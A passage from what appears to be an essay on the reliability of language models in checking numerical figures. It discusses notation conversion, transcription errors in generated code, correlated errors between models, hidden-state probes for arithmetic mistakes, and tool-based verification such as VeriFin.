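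A more targeted remedy is to convert all figures to one notation before comparing them. In the training example, the limit of 10²⁶ becomes 100 septillion (100 × 10²⁴), so the model only has to compare 94 with 100. Working in familiar numerals should help, since *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* found that a key to the digits was the most effective aid for arithmetic in other scripts.

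Converting number words to scientific notation moves the risk of error to an earlier step, where it is easier to check. A reviewer can see at once whether a model has turned 94 septillion into 9.4 × 10²⁵ or 9.4 × 10²⁴. But the right conversion can depend on the language. In French and German, a *septillion* is 10⁴², so a model that reads reports in several languages has to apply the convention each report uses.

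### Running code

A model can also write a program to make the comparison. In Python, 9.4e25 > 1e26 returns False every time. The program doesn't depend on how the model represents size, and it doesn't get less accurate as the numbers get closer. A model that wrongly chose 685 over 791 as the number closer to 785 would have got it right by subtracting in code.

The model still has to copy the figures into the program. If it writes 9.4e26 by mistake, the program runs without an error message and reports that the run is over the limit. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, tested how accurately 11 open models copied lists of decimals that were each about 28 digits long. With 100 numbers, 44% of runs in one batch and 39% in another contained every number exactly. With 300 or 500 numbers, no run did. The best run with 500 included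 271 of them.

Some of these failures may come from limits on response length, and few real checks involve hundreds of 28-digit numbers. But small risks add up even in easier tasks. If a model copies each figure correctly with probability q, independently of the others, it copies all N correctly with probability

q^N.

If a model is right about each figure 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 90% chance of getting all of 100 figures right and a 61% chance of getting all of 500 right. Haque and colleagues found that models did worse than this on long lists, because their accuracy on each number also fell.

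The usual solution is for the program to read the figures directly from the source file, so the model never retypes them. If the source is a scanned page or a paragraph of text, a second program can at least check that every number in the code also appears in the source. This check would catch 9.4e26, provided the program recognises different notations for the same quantity, but it would miss a figure taken from the wrong column.

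### Is a second model an independent check?

A second checker helps most if it fails on different cases from the first. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. If they always fail on the same cases, both are wrong in 10%, and the second adds nothing. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a run crosses a limit, two wrong checkers always give the same answer, so comparing their answers can't reveal the mistake.

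Models tend to make the same errors on general tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four models in a comparison of GPT-4.1 and Claude models were wrong on 6 of 46 difficult science questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

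These were mostly multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, in which one wrong option may be especially plausible. Different models' errors in reading or comparing numbers could overlap less. But we have reason to expect some overlap, because Štefánik and colleagues found that different models encode numbers in very similar ways. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025), the precision of a model's number embeddings explained a large portion of its errors in elementary arithmetic. If two models encode the same numbers imprecisely, they may make errors in the same calculations.

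No one appears to have directly tested whether different language models make errors independently when checking quantities. Researchers could give two models the same paired-notation test and compare how often both are wrong on the same case with the product of their separate error rates. If each model is wrong on 10% of cases, both being wrong on about 1% would suggest independence. A rate well above 1% would mean that the second model catches fewer of the first's errors than its own error rate suggests. Until someone runs this test, a check by a different method, such as a program or a person with the original document, is safer than a check by another language model.

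### Could probes flag errors?

A probe might detect from a model's hidden states that the model is about to give a wrong answer. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested this in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, using Gemma 2 2B on sums of three-digit numbers. Their probes predicted both the first digit the model would write and the first digit of the right answer, and flagged an error when the two differed. Several versions classified the model's first digit as right or wrong with more than 90% accuracy.

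The two numbers were readable by layer 5, but probes could recover the right answer only in much later layers. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that the probes were not adding the numbers themselves. The model had apparently worked out at least part of an answer that it then failed to write.

The method also worked on written reasoning in word problems, where it was right about 80 to 90% of the time. The researchers asked the model to redo the steps that the probes had flagged, which corrected up to 11% of its wrong steps without making any correct ones wrong.

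In these tests, about half of the model's answers were wrong. A model good enough to check quantities makes far fewer mistakes, so a larger share of the answers a probe flags as wrong will be correct. Suppose a probe is right 90% of the time about both correct and incorrect answers, and 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong. It will flag 9 of the wrong answers and 99 of the 990 correct ones, so only one in 12 flagged answers will be wrong.

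Using probes to catch errors also requires access to a model's internal values, which users of most commercial models don't have. Probes may also depend on notation, as Yuchi and colleagues' size probes did, so a probe trained on sums in digits would need its own paired test. And a probe that detects faulty addition can't be expected to flag a figure that the model took from the wrong year but added correctly.

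### Do good tools make the internal question unimportant?

An accountant with a spreadsheet doesn't need to be good at mental arithmetic. Similarly, how a language model represents 94 septillion shouldn't matter if a program compares it with other numbers. Developers could give models reliable tools and ignore how the models represent numbers internally.

*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) provides good evidence for this view. Its system checks answers to questions about company accounts. A language model works out which figures, period and formula a question requires. Software then takes the figures from machine-readable tags in the company's filing and confirms the formula against the filing, the question or a list of standard definitions. A solver tests whether the proposed answer matches the figures and formula, allowing for rounding. If the system can't establish a figure or a formula,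 it gives no verdict.

VeriFin accepted no answers known to be wrong in tests with six models and three sets of questions. A language model acting as judge accepted 9 of GPT-5.5's wrong answers in one set and 31 in another. The judge's published scores imply that it accepted all but one of the answers in each of these two sets, right or wrong, so it was hardly checking them. However, VeriFin rejected 34 right answers in the same two sets and gave no verdict on 100 of the 470 questions.

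One reply is that a tool can only solve the problem it is given. Hall and colleagues traced some of the false rejections to the system using the wrong period, quantity or sign. In one case, it checked a correct answer for 2025 against figures for 2026. These errors show that tools aren't sufficient, but not that how a model encodes numbers matters, because a model with a perfect abstract code for quantity could still choose the wrong year.

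Number codes matter more when a model has to decide what to check and whether a result is plausible. Suppose a model reads a safety report that mentions 94 septillion operations, and a program later returns 9.4 × 10²⁸ because of a unit error. If the model has a sense of size that works across notations, it could notice that the second figure is a thousand times the first. Otherwise, it might accept the result because the program ran without crashing and the digits match.

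Developers can reduce this dependence by having software extract and compare every figure, as VeriFin does. This is practical for company filings because they have standard tags. Reports on training runs, laboratory measurements or evaluation scores may lack such tags, in which case a language model has to find the figures in ordinary text and work out their units. A paired-notation test should therefore cover the whole system, including its tools, and take its cases from the kind of documents the system will check.
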